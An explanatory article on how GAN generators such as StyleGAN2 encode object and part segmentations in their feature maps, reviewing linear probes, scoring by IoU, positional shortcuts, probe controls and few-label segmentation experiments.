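# How GAN generators encode object and part segmentations in their internal features

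## How a GAN builds an image, and what it means to find a segmentation inside it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new images resembling those in a collection of photographs. It consists of two neural networks: a generator, which turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Both are trained without labels describing what the photographs show. Researchers nevertheless found that the numbers a trained generator computes at intermediate steps track which pixels belong to the hair and which to the nose, or which to the bed and which to the wall, and that a very simple classifier can often extract this information. The significance of that finding depends on how a generator turns random numbers into an image and on what it means to "find" a segmentation inside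 it.

### Training without labels

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a game with a single score. Training pushes the discriminator D to make the score large and the generator G to make it small:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real photograph, z is the random vector (the latent code), and D gives the probability that its input is real. The score rises when D assigns high probabilities to photographs and low ones to generated images. Training alternates between the two networks. One step uses a batch of photographs and a batch of generated images to adjust the discriminator's weights and raise the score. The next step draws fresh latent codes and adjusts the generator's weights to lower it. The generator never receives a photograph, and its weights change only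 through the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction to change each generated pixel so that D assigns the image a higher probability of being real.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which generated images follow the same distribution as the photographs and D outputs ½ everywhere. Real training does not reach this solution. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists common problems, including mode collapse, in which the generator returns the same output for many different latent codes. After training, practitioners usually discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

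The formula has no term for a class, caption or mask. Conditional GANs do take such inputs, and a few generate an image to fit a given segmentation mask. Finding a segmentation inside those few would be unsurprising, so the interesting cases are unconditional GANs, which learn from photographs alone.

People still choose the training photographs. *DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021) needed a separate generator for each category: cars, faces, cats, birds and bedrooms. Software also aligned and cropped the 70,000 portraits in FFHQ, a dataset used to train many face generators, so the eyes are in roughly the same place in every picture. A pixel's position alone is therefore a good guide to which part of a face it shows. Position is much less informative in a bedroom, so results on rooms and buildings are worth reading alongside the more impressive ones on faces.

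### From latent code to pixels

Karras, Aila and colleagues presented Progressive GAN in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). It has the simplest layout of the generators discussed here. Its version for 1024×1024 faces starts from a latent code of 512 numbers. The first layer turns this code into a 4×4 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Such a grid is called a feature map, and each of its 512 channels (one number per position) is called a unit.

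A convolution then recomputes the numbers at each position from the 3×3 neighbourhood around it. Next comes upsampling: the generator copies each position into a 2×2 block, which doubles the width and height, and two more convolutions rework the enlarged map. Eight doublings lead from 4×4 to 1024×1024. The number of channels shrinks on the way:

| Size of the map | Channels | Area of the final image under one position |
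|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 512 | 256×256 pixels |
| 8×8 | 512 | 128×128 |
| 16×16 | 512 | 64×64 |
| 32×32 | 512 | 32×32 |
| 64×64 | 256 | 16×16 |
| 128×128 | 128 | 8×8 |
| 256×256 | 64 | 4×4 |
| 512×512 | 32 | 2×2 |
| 1024×1024 | 16 | 1×1 |

The last layer has only 51 of the generator's 23.1 million parameters. It computes the red, green and blue of each pixel as weighted sums of that pixel's 16 remaining channels, so the earlier layers have already determined whether the pixel is part of an eye or a cheek. The name "progressive" refers to training, which began with 4×4 images and added the larger layers one resolution at a time.

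Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) changed how the latent code gets in. Their StyleGAN, from *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, first passes z through an eight-layer mapping network to obtain a second vector, w, also of 512 numbers. The image-making part then starts from a 4×4×512 block of learned constants, identical for every image. After each convolution, w steps in through an operation called adaptive instance normalization:

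$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

StyleGAN shifts and rescales the map of unit i to mean zero and variance one, then multiplies it by one number and adds another, both computed from w. These two numbers (the unit's "style") are the same at every position, so w cannot directly place a nose at a particular spot. It can only scale and shift a unit's whole map, and the layout of a given face has to emerge as the convolutions combine units whose values already differ from place to place. StyleGAN also adds random noise to each pixel after each convolution, but this mostly changes fine detail, such as the placement of individual hairs, and doesn't affect pose or identity.

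Because each layer has its own style, one can feed one image's code to some layers and another image's code to the rest. When Karras and colleagues did this with faces, styles copied at 4×4 and 8×8 carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Styles copied at 16×16 and 32×32 carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those from 64×64 upward carried over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. In bedrooms, the coarse layers controlled the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the choice of furniture, and the fine ones colours and materials. These results hint at where in the generator to look for objects, but they concern what a layer's style controls, which may differ from what its feature map contains.

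StyleGAN2, the version most of the later experiments use, keeps this plan. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced blob-like flaws in StyleGAN's images to the normalization step and replaced it with a rescaling of the convolution weights. They also dropped progressive growing and had the generator form the image as a sum of colour contributions from every resolution. Giving each layer its own w, a scheme known as w+, helps when editing real photographs because it lets the generator match a given picture more closely, including pictures it could not produce from a single w.

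GANs no longer lead image generation. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) dates the change to the denoising diffusion models of 2020, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, and which soon surpassed GANs in quality and diversity. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the leading methods are now diffusion models and their relatives, transformers that predict an image piece by piece, and hybrids of the two, while GANs are still used where single-pass speed or fine control through the latent code matters most. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) also uses adversarial training as a finishing stage, adding a GAN loss to diffusion models after their ordinary training.

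Most of the core experiments on hidden segmentations appeared between 2018 and 2023 because the StyleGAN family was then among the leading image generators and anyone could download its trained weights. GANs are also convenient to study because one pass through the network produces one image and one set of feature maps, whereas a diffusion model runs its network tens or hundreds of times per image and produces new features each time.

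### One vector for each pixel

The feature maps come in different sizes, so it is not obvious which of their numbers correspond to a given pixel. Zhang and colleagues use a simple method that most later work shares. They generate an image, keep the feature map from every layer, enlarge all the maps to the size of the largest, and stack them. A pixel's feature vector consists of the numbers at that pixel's position in every map in the stack.

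In DatasetGAN the vector has 5,056 entries. The figure matches two layers at each resolution from 4×4 to 512×512, with the channel counts given above:

$$8 \times 512 + 2 \times 256 + 2 \times 128 + 2 \times 64 + 2 \times 32 = 5056$$

The generator's feature vectors for all the pixels in a 512×512 image contain about 1.3 billion numbers. Zhang and colleagues could not process so many at once, so they trained their classifiers on random samples of pixels.

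About four fifths of the vector's entries (4,096) come from maps of 32×32 or smaller, where one position covers at least 16×16 pixels of a 512×512 image. Two adjacent pixels usually have almost the same values in these entries and differ mainly in the remaining 960. A single pixel's vector therefore also contains compressed information about its surroundings. This gives a classifier that uses the vector a large advantage over one that uses only the pixel's colour, since skin on the nose and cheek can be exactly the same colour.

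### Segmentations and how to score them

A semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with the class of thing it shows, such as tree, bed or sky. A part segmentation does the same for the parts of an object. Whoever defines the labels decides how fine the divisions are. Xu and Zheng (2021) divided faces into 15 regions in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, while Zhang and colleagues labelled 34 parts of a face and 32 parts of a car.

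The usual score for a predicted mask is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the reference mask divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the nose covers 20 of them. A classifier marks 25 pixels as nose, and 15 of those are right. The intersection is 15 and the union is 20 + 25 − 15 = 30, so the IoU for the nose is 0.5. The share of all pixels classified correctly is much higher, at 85 out of 100.

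The mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the IoUs for each class. In the same example, the background covers 80 pixels, and the classifier marks 75 as background, 70 of them correctly, for an IoU of 70/85, or about 0.82. The mIoU is then about 0.66. A nose counts as much as the whole background, so a classifier that handles large regions well and small ones badly gets a low mIoU. For the same reason, an mIoU over 34 parts is not comparable to one over 15 regions.

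Generated images come with no reference mask. A person must draw one by hand, or a segmentation network trained on other, human-labelled pictures must predict one, which is then called a pseudo-label. Xu and Zheng used pseudo-labels for their main measurements, so their IoU scores measure agreement with another network, including that network's mistakes.

### Present, readable, used

Every generator contains a segmentation in the sense that one can be computed from its internal features. Write r for the feature map at some layer and f for the layers after it, so that the image is x = f(r). If a procedure s can segment the image, then s(f(r)) is a segmentation computed from r. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point this out in *GAN Dissection*, an early study of which units correspond to which objects, and therefore study how r encodes an object class, not whether it does. Xu and Zheng likewise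 call it "unsurprising at all" that one can deduce the segmentation from the feature maps, and study how easily one can do so.

In StyleGAN, however, later layers receive further styles and noise, so an early feature map determines the image only in combination with those later inputs.

Segmentation information can be present in the features without being easy to extract, and how easy it is depends on the model used to extract it. A deep network can find edges and recognise shapes by itself, so its success reveals little about the features. A weighted sum of the entries in one pixel's vector can do neither, so when it is enough, as it is for the linear probe that Xu and Zheng built, the generator's own layers must have largely separated the classes already.

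If a linear probe fails to find a structure in a network's features, the structure may be missing, or it may be encoded nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that networks store concepts as directions in their feature space, cites studies of language models in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure better than a linear one. The survey also describes a way of scoring probes that accounts for how much training data they need. By that measure, a segmentation that a classifier can learn from one annotated image is more accessible than one that takes thousands.

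Even if information is present in the generator's features and easy to read from them, the generator may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that features can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an example in image-recognition transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, activations at the same positions did influence the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

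Linear probes can have this problem too, since the probes used on the counting transformers were linear. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe may pick up features it doesn't use. The counting transformers are evidence against the claim about linear probes.

Bau and colleagues asked whether objects in a GAN's images emerge as "pure pixel patterns" or whether the network has internal variables for objects such as doors and trees, and, if it does, whether those variables cause the objects to appear or only correlate with them. A probe for hair could achieve a high IoU by reading units that draw fine parallel strands, even if no part of the generator represented hair as a region and other parts determined where the strands went. A high IoU therefore doesn't show that the generator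 has a variable for hair, or that such a variable causes hair to appear. Testing this requires changing the features and seeing how the image changes.

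## Linear probes: reading a segmentation with weighted sums

Xu and Zheng made the most direct measurement of how well a weighted sum of a generator's features can recover a segmentation. Their probe, the Linear Semantic Extractor (LSE), computes a score for every class at each pixel using only multiplication and addition, then labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. They tested it on nine pretrained generators, alongside two small neural networks that take the same features as input.

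### How the extractor works

Suppose the generator has N layers and there are m classes. Layer i produces a feature map x_i with c_i channels. The LSE has a matrix T_i for that layer, with m rows and c_i columns, and applies it at each position of the map. This turns c_i features into m class scores. The LSE then enlarges each map of scores to the size of the image, an operation written u_i, and adds the maps up:

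$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} u_i(T_i x_i)$$

The sum leaves out layer N, which outputs the image itself.

Take a pixel with two features from one layer, (2, 0.5), and two from another, (−1, 1), and three classes:

| Class | Weights for the first layer | Weights for the second layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Skin | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Background | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2 + 1 = −1 |

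The LSE labels the pixel as hair. Training sets the weights by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a pixel with correct class Y is

$$\ell = \log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{S[k]}\Big) - S[Y]$$

averaged over all pixels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class. Here the scores correspond to probabilities of about 0.61 for hair, 0.37 for skin and 0.02 for background, so the loss is 0.49 if the pixel really is hair and 0.99 if it is skin. If it is skin, a training step adds a small multiple of the pixel's features to the skin weights and subtracts smaller multiples from the other two rows, mostly from hair. The generator's own weights stay frozen throughout.

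The LSE computes scores on the small maps and enlarges them afterwards, but the opposite order gives the same result. Enlarging by interpolation makes each new value a weighted average of its neighbours. If two neighbours have the values 2 and 4 and the class weight is 3, one can average first (3, then 9) or multiply first (6 and 12, then 9). Xu and Zheng prove this for the general case of four neighbours and a whole matrix. The formula therefore becomes

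$$S = T X, \qquad T = [\,T_1 \;\; T_2 \;\; \dots \;\; T_{N-1}\,]$$

where X is the stack of enlarged feature maps. At each pixel, the LSE takes the pixel feature vector and computes its dot product with one row of T per class. Each class thus has one direction in the stacked feature space. For StyleGAN2 faces, T has 15 rows and 5,568 columns, or 83,520 weights in all.

### Classes as cones

The LSE adds no constant to its scores. Doubling the features in the example gives 5, 4 and −2, and the pixel is still hair. Only the direction of a feature vector matters, so the vectors that the LSE assigns to class k form a cone with its tip at the origin:

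$$R_k = \{x : T^{(k)}x > T^{(j)}x \ \text{ for all } j \neq k\}$$

where T^(k) is the row for class k. The cone is convex: any mixture of two hair vectors is also a hair vector. Its boundary with skin depends on the difference between the two rows, here (1, −2, 0, −0.5). Adding the same vector to every row would change no label and no probability, so the "hair direction" has meaning only relative to the directions for the other classes.

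Xu and Zheng also tested a stronger idea, that the vectors of each class gather around a single centre. They generated 3,000 portraits with a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, and labelled the pixels with UNet, a segmentation network. They scaled every pixel's feature vector to length one, averaged the vectors of each class, and rescaled each average to length one. Then they labelled pixels by the nearest centre, which amounts to using the centres as the rows of T without training any weights. The masks look reasonable, with errors that Xu and Zheng attribute to inaccurate boundaries between classes. They published example pictures but no IoU, so it is hard to tell how much worse this method is than the trained probe.

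In *Semantic Controllable Image Generation in Few-shot Settings*, the master's thesis on the same work, Xu (2021) measured how tightly the classes cluster by collecting 4,000 feature vectors per class and computing the average cosine similarity within and between classes. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular. In StyleGAN2, nose pixels have an average similarity of 0.78 to one another and 0.24 to skin pixels. Hair pixels average 0.65 with one another and 0.39 with background pixels. Hat pixels, however, are slightly more similar to background pixels (0.35) than to one another (0.31). The trained LSE also does badly on hats, with an IoU of 11.1%, compared with 92.9% for hair.

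Separability by the LSE is also a fairly weak condition. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022), which builds a clustering method on the LSE's findings, notes that classes the LSE can separate may still not be separable by binary linear classifiers.

### Scores for nine generators

For each generator, Xu and Zheng produced 51,200 images to train the probe and another 10,000 to test it. The pseudo-labels for faces came from UNet, a segmentation network trained on 30,000 portraits with hand-drawn masks. Xu and Zheng merged pairs of classes that differ only in location, such as left eye and right eye, which left 15 classes. The pseudo-labels for bedrooms and churches came from another segmentation network, DeepLabV3.

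DeepLabV3 distinguishes 150 classes, most of which never appear in these images. Xu and Zheng trained their readers on all 150 and kept every class on which at least one reader reached an IoU of 10%. This removes irrelevant classes, but it would also remove any object that the generator draws but every reader segments poorly, which would raise the averages.

The two nonlinear readers, NSE-1 and NSE-2, used the same training images and settings. NSE-1 passes each feature map through three convolutional layers, then adds up the results. NSE-2 starts from the coarsest map and repeatedly enlarges and refines its hidden features as it takes in the finer maps. The table gives the mIoU in per cent.

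| Generator | Images | Classes | LSE | NSE-1 | NSE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Faces | 15 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | 13 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | 6 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 49.5 |
| StyleGAN | Faces | 15 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | 19 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 38.9 |
| StyleGAN | Churches | 10 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 34.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 15 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
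| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 16 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 11 | 37.7 | 38.7 | 35.3 |

The LSE always scores within 3.4 points of the best nonlinear extractor, and usually within two. Xu and Zheng conclude that a well-trained GAN encodes the classes linearly.

Comparisons between generators need more care, because the class lists differ. On churches, Progressive GAN's average of 51.3% covers six classes, while StyleGAN2's average of 37.7% covers eleven, including hard ones such as people and cars. On the five classes that both lists contain (building, sky, tree, road and grass), the LSE averages 57.4% for Progressive GAN and 66.1% for StyleGAN2. The face results are difficult to compare for a different reason, which is that StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ and the two older generators on CelebA-HQ.

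To see which layers matter, Xu and Zheng trained a version of the LSE that also rewards each layer's map for being a good segmentation by itself. The layout becomes finer from input to output, and the layers richest in class information are often near the middle. Reading all layers together may be important. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, report that linear probes reading a single layer each did poorly at recovering scene properties such as depth and surface orientation, and suggest that the information is spread throughout the network.

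### Training on a handful of images

If straight boundaries already separate the classes, a linear probe should need few examples to find those boundaries. Xu reasons that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, because a linear probe's loss is convex, and that a probe whose form matches the way the generator encodes classes is unlikely to overfit. Xu and Zheng trained the LSE on 1, 4, 8 and 16 labelled StyleGAN2 images, five times for each number of images. The table gives the average mIoU, with the share of the full probe's score in brackets.

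| Training images | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 (69.8%) | 21.5 (39.8%) | 19.7 (52.2%) |
| 4 | 64.8 (81.4%) | 36.5 (67.8%) | 24.2 (64.3%) |
| 8 | 68.4 (85.8%) | 38.6 (71.6%) | 26.3 (69.7%) |
| 16 | 70.2 (88.1%) | 42.2 (78.3%) | 27.7 (73.5%) |
| 51,200 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 37.7 |

Sixteen training images, compared with 51,200 in the full set, are enough for most of the score. This is stronger evidence of accessible structure than the full probe's result, because a probe trained on 51,200 images might identify a class by combining many weak clues. Xu and Zheng also built image-editing tools on a probe trained with only eight images.

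Rare classes limit the method, because a sample of 16 portraits may not include any glasses. The size of the feature space is also a problem when only one image has labels. *Self-Supervised One-Shot Learning for Automatic Segmentation of StyleGAN Images* (2023) first compresses the features into a smaller space without using labels, then uses the one annotated image.

### How much the small gap proves

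The argument for linear encoding is that nonlinear readers do hardly any better than the linear one, so it depends on how well the nonlinear readers were trained. NSE-2 beats the LSE on all three face generators but scores lower on all six bedroom and church generators. A network with several hidden layers should be able to come close to whatever a weighted sum computes, so the lower scores are probably due to its training. All three readers used the same learning rate and schedule. A better-tuned nonlinear reader might therefore beat the LSE by a larger margin, though nobody knows how much larger.

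The measured gap may also overstate the benefit of nonlinearity. The LSE uses one position in each feature map, while three successive 3×3 convolutions let NSE-1 use a 7×7 neighbourhood, and some of NSE-1's lead may come from this extra context. A fairer comparison would restrict the nonlinear probe to a single pixel's vector, as with the small nonlinear classifiers in DatasetGAN.

The averages also hide large differences between classes. For StyleGAN2 faces, Xu and Zheng report similar LSE and NSE-1 scores on noses (94.7% and 95.4%) but very different ones on earrings (22.8% and 34.0%). For StyleGAN bedrooms, the scores are 88.8% and 89.9% on beds, and 11.0% and 24.1% on lights. The claim of linear encoding fits large and common regions much better than small ones.

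The LSE and NSE-1 can also score similarly because both do poorly. On StyleGAN2 churches, the LSE reaches 97% of NSE-1's score, but that score is only 38.7. The LSE's IoU is 97.5% for sky, 17.6% for people, and 12.8% for cars. The features may hold little information about cars, cars may be too rare to learn from, or DeepLabV3 may often mislabel the generated cars. The small gap between the LSE and NSE-1 doesn't show which explanation is right.

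### Agreement with another network

Xu and Zheng used pseudo-labels because annotating tens of thousands of generated images by hand would have cost too much. Even the "annotated" images in their few-label experiments were labeled by segmentation networks rather than by a person. Errors in these labels can raise or lower a probe's score. If UNet always draws the hairline slightly too low, a probe that learns to do the same is scored as correct. If UNet misses an earring that the probe finds, the probe is scored as wrong.

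*StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023) provides some evidence of the second kind of error. The paper compares lamp masks output by a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms with those of EVA-2, a leading segmentation network. The StyleGAN masks included lamps that EVA-2 had missed, so the measured IoU of 71.9% for lamps probably understates the quality of the StyleGAN masks.

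Galeev, Sofiiuk and colleagues (2020) ran a closely related experiment with human labels in *Learning High-Resolution Domain-Specific Representations with a GAN Generator*. They hand-labeled hair and background in StyleGAN portraits, trained a small decoder on the generator's features, and tested it on 30 other hand-labeled portraits. One training image gave reasonable masks, and quality improved only slowly beyond ten. The experiment doesn't test the LSE's central claim, because the decoder was nonlinear and had just two classes. But it does make it unlikely that the readable structure is only an artifact of UNet's labeling.

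### Position as a shortcut

A probe could exploit the fixed layout of aligned portraits even though nobody gives it the pixel's coordinates, provided the features contain them.

They do. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, explain where the coordinates come from. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so if its input has the same statistics everywhere, its output should too. At the edge of a feature map, however, part of the 3×3 neighbourhood lies outside the map, and most generators fill the missing places with zeros. Suppose the inputs are random with average value c. The expected output at position i is then

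$$\mathbb{E}(y_i) = b + c \sum_{k} w_k \, \mathbb{1}[x_k \text{ is not padding}]$$

where b is a constant, w_k are the weights, and the last factor is 0 for padding and 1 otherwise. With c = 1, b = 0 and all nine weights equal to 1, the expected output is 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. Later convolutions spread this difference inward. StyleGAN has another source of position as well, since its 4×4 block of learned constants differs from place to place.

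To isolate the effect of padding, Xu and colleagues set every position of StyleGAN2's constant block to the same value. The images still had structured borders. In a StyleGAN2 without padding, the same change produced a single colour or pattern over the whole image. Progressive GAN depends heavily on padding. When Xu and colleagues trained it without padding on cropped portraits, a measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from 4.1 to 8.5, and the faces lost their structure. Supplying explicit coordinates at the input reduced the distance to 5.7.

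A probe that used only position would mark the same nose-shaped region in every image. If that region has width w and the real nose has the same shape but lies a distance s to one side, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s). For a nose 20 pixels wide, a shift of 5 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.6. To match the LSE's 94.7% on noses, the shift could be only about half a pixel. Portraits vary more than that because heads turn and noses differ in size, so position can't explain the whole score.

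Position can still explain part of the result, because a weighted sum can combine clues. In Progressive GAN, a pixel's colour is itself a weighted sum of its last features, so a probe could add "skin-coloured" to "near the centre" and guess "nose" fairly well without any feature that represents noses. Results are harder to explain this way for objects with no fixed place in the image, such as the paintings and lamps in StyleGAN2's bedrooms, where the LSE reaches 69.3% and 59.3%. These scores are lower than the 94.7% for noses, but they are better evidence for a map of objects.

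One could measure the shortcut with a simple baseline that gives every pixel the label most common at its position in the training masks, and then report how far the LSE's score exceeds the baseline's. Xu and Zheng report no such baseline, and there appears to be none published for GAN segmentation probes.

### Random weights and random labels

A high score may also come from the network's architecture or the probe itself, rather than from what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It reviews many cases in which analysis methods found plausible structure in neural networks with random weights, and shows that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from an untrained language model. It recommends running the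 same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting the difference.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the internal features of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, to separate the most eye-catching object from its background, using pseudo-labels from a separate network. They scored the probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas and runs somewhat higher than IoU. The probes scored 0.85 on the trained model and at most 0.30 on a randomised one, so most of the readable structure came from training. That gap doesn't carry over to GANs trained on faces, where the randomised baseline could be much higher because every image has nearly the same layout.

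Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for a segmentation probe on a GAN. One obstacle is that a generator with random weights produces no faces, so there is nothing to label. An experimenter could use masks from the trained generator's images, but the probe would then learn mainly from position. Using partly trained generators or randomising one block of layers at a time would be more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests both methods for networks in general.

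The closest result for GANs is in *Generator Knows What Discriminator Should Learn in Unconditional GANs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022). They grouped similar positions in StyleGAN2's 32×32 feature maps at several points in training. Even early on, the groups showed the rough shape and location of objects, as did the generated images. This fits the idea that the segmentation develops along with the generator's ability to produce images, but they reported no measurements and did not include a generator from the very start of training. Du and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, finding that face generators with better images also gave more accurate maps of surface orientation. But this may be only because the networks that supplied the reference maps work better on realistic faces.

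Training a probe on random labels tests the probe rather than the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech from a language model's features. As a control, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

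| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The extra 0.1 points for the nonlinear probe, NSE-1, could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise, and need not reveal anything more about the generator. This supports Xu and Zheng's choice of a linear probe. But the linear probe also learned a good deal of nonsense, so it still needs a control.

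Pixels have no vocabulary to attach random labels to, so a control for the LSE would need to use something else, most obviously position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses two such controls. One gives every state at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so the probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the frequency of each label there but removes its link to the individual case. For portraits, the second control would mean swapping each pixel's label with the label at the same place in another portrait. A probe that relied on position alone would do equally well with the shuffled labels. Nobody seems to have run this control on a GAN's features either.

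*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Its own probe, which works by prompting a language model, reached 74.5% on random tags, although other tests indicated that this probe learned little by itself. If the features identify each word, they already contain much of the information needed to predict its random tag. Similarly, if pixels were given random labels by position, a high score would partly measure how precisely the features encode position.

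One control experiment exists for StyleGAN, but it tests a different method. Bhattad and colleagues obtained their masks by adding a fixed offset to the latent code, which made the generator draw the mask instead of the photograph. To check that such a search can't produce every transformation, they looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the image, and found none. But swapping halves requires moving content across the picture, which is much harder than relabelling each pixel in place. The failure shows that StyleGAN can't perform every image transformation on demand, but not how well it, or a probe on its features, could assign arbitrary labels to pixels without moving content.

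## Few-label experiments: segmenting parts from one to ten annotated images

Xu and Zheng's probe kept about 70% of its full score on faces when they trained it on a single labelled image. A 512×512 portrait provides 262,144 labelled pixels, but they show only one nose. The probe can therefore fit the training image using anything that distinguishes that nose from the rest of the picture, such as its redness or the light falling on it. Whether it then finds noses on other people depends on the generator's features.

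For a linear probe the dependence is exact. Each step of plain gradient descent adds multiples of the labelled pixels' feature vectors to the weights. If the weights start at zero, the final weights for class k are a weighted sum of those vectors, and the score of a pixel x in a new image is

$$S_k(x) = \sum_{p} a_{p,k}\,(x_p \cdot x)$$

where p runs over the labelled pixels and training sets the numbers a. In effect, the probe compares the new pixel with the labelled ones. It can succeed only if the vectors of different people's noses already resemble one another more than they resemble the vectors of cheeks.

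Endo and Kanamori (2021), in *Few-shot Semantic Image Synthesis Using StyleGAN Prior*, fitted no weights. They used the nearest-centre method that Xu and Zheng also tried, but averaged each class's StyleGAN2 features over a single labelled image. The masks were often noisy and distorted, but good enough to train a second network that generates images to fit a given layout. The method worked poorly on ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, where many classes never appear in the few labelled examples.

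Because position is a possible shortcut in aligned portraits, success with one label is more telling for objects that move around the frame.

### From one annotated face to a segmentation network

Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), in *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. They took StyleGAN2 generators that others had trained on faces, cars and horses, and built a feature vector for each pixel from all the feature maps between 4×4 and 512×512. For cars and horses, they generated a few images and drew the part masks by hand. For faces, they used real portraits from CelebAMask-HQ, which includes part masks.

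A real portrait has no feature maps in the generator, so they first had to find a latent code that reproduces it. This is GAN inversion:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \ell\big(G(w),\, x\big)$$

Here x is the photograph and ℓ measures how much two images differ. The procedure generates an image from a starting code, compares it with the photograph, adjusts the code to reduce the difference, and repeats. The feature maps that produce the final image then serve as the photograph's feature maps.

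Tritrong and colleagues used two versions of the reader, the network that turns features into labels. One was a small neural network with two hidden layers that takes a single pixel's feature vector. The other was a convolutional network that also uses the surrounding pixels, in a window about 60 positions wide. To segment a new photograph, they inverted it and ran the reader on the resulting features.

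They scored the masks by weighted IoU, which weights each class by its area. In the earlier example of a 20-pixel nose with an IoU of 0.5 and an 80-pixel background with an IoU of 0.82, the weighted IoU is 0.76 and the mIoU is 0.66. The table gives weighted IoU as percentages on CelebAMask-HQ faces.

| Annotated images | Convolutional reader, 10 classes | Single-pixel reader, 10 classes | Convolutional reader, 3 classes | Single-pixel reader, 3 classes |
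|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 77.8 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 77.2 | 83.5 | 77.2 |

One annotated image is enough to reach most of the final score. The single-pixel reader does slightly worse with ten images than with five, which suggests that differences of about two points may be noise. Tritrong and colleagues give one score per setting and don't report how much it varies with the choice of training image.

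Weighting by area also makes the results look better. With ten annotated images, the convolutional reader has a weighted average of 85.2, but its unweighted average over the ten classes is 68.2. It scores 90.0 on facial skin and 82.9 on the nose, but only 27.0 on ears and 23.6 on clothes.

### How many labels the features are worth

To measure how much annotation the GAN features save, Tritrong and colleagues trained a UNet directly on portraits and their masks. The UNet needed about 150 annotated portraits to match their one-label result and about 500 to match their ten-label result.

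These ratios depend heavily on the baseline. StyleGAN2 had already learned from 70,000 unlabelled portraits, while the UNet had only its annotated ones. Galeev and colleagues trained their light decoder on 20 hand-labelled StyleGAN images of cars, used it to label many more generated images, and trained the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ on those. They also trained the same network on 20 labelled photographs. On 80 real test photographs, the IoU for cars was 94.1% with the generated images and 69.8% with the labelled photographs. When both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most of the gap closed, with scores of 96.1% and 90.5%. For hair, again with pretraining, the scores were 87.6% and 81.9%.

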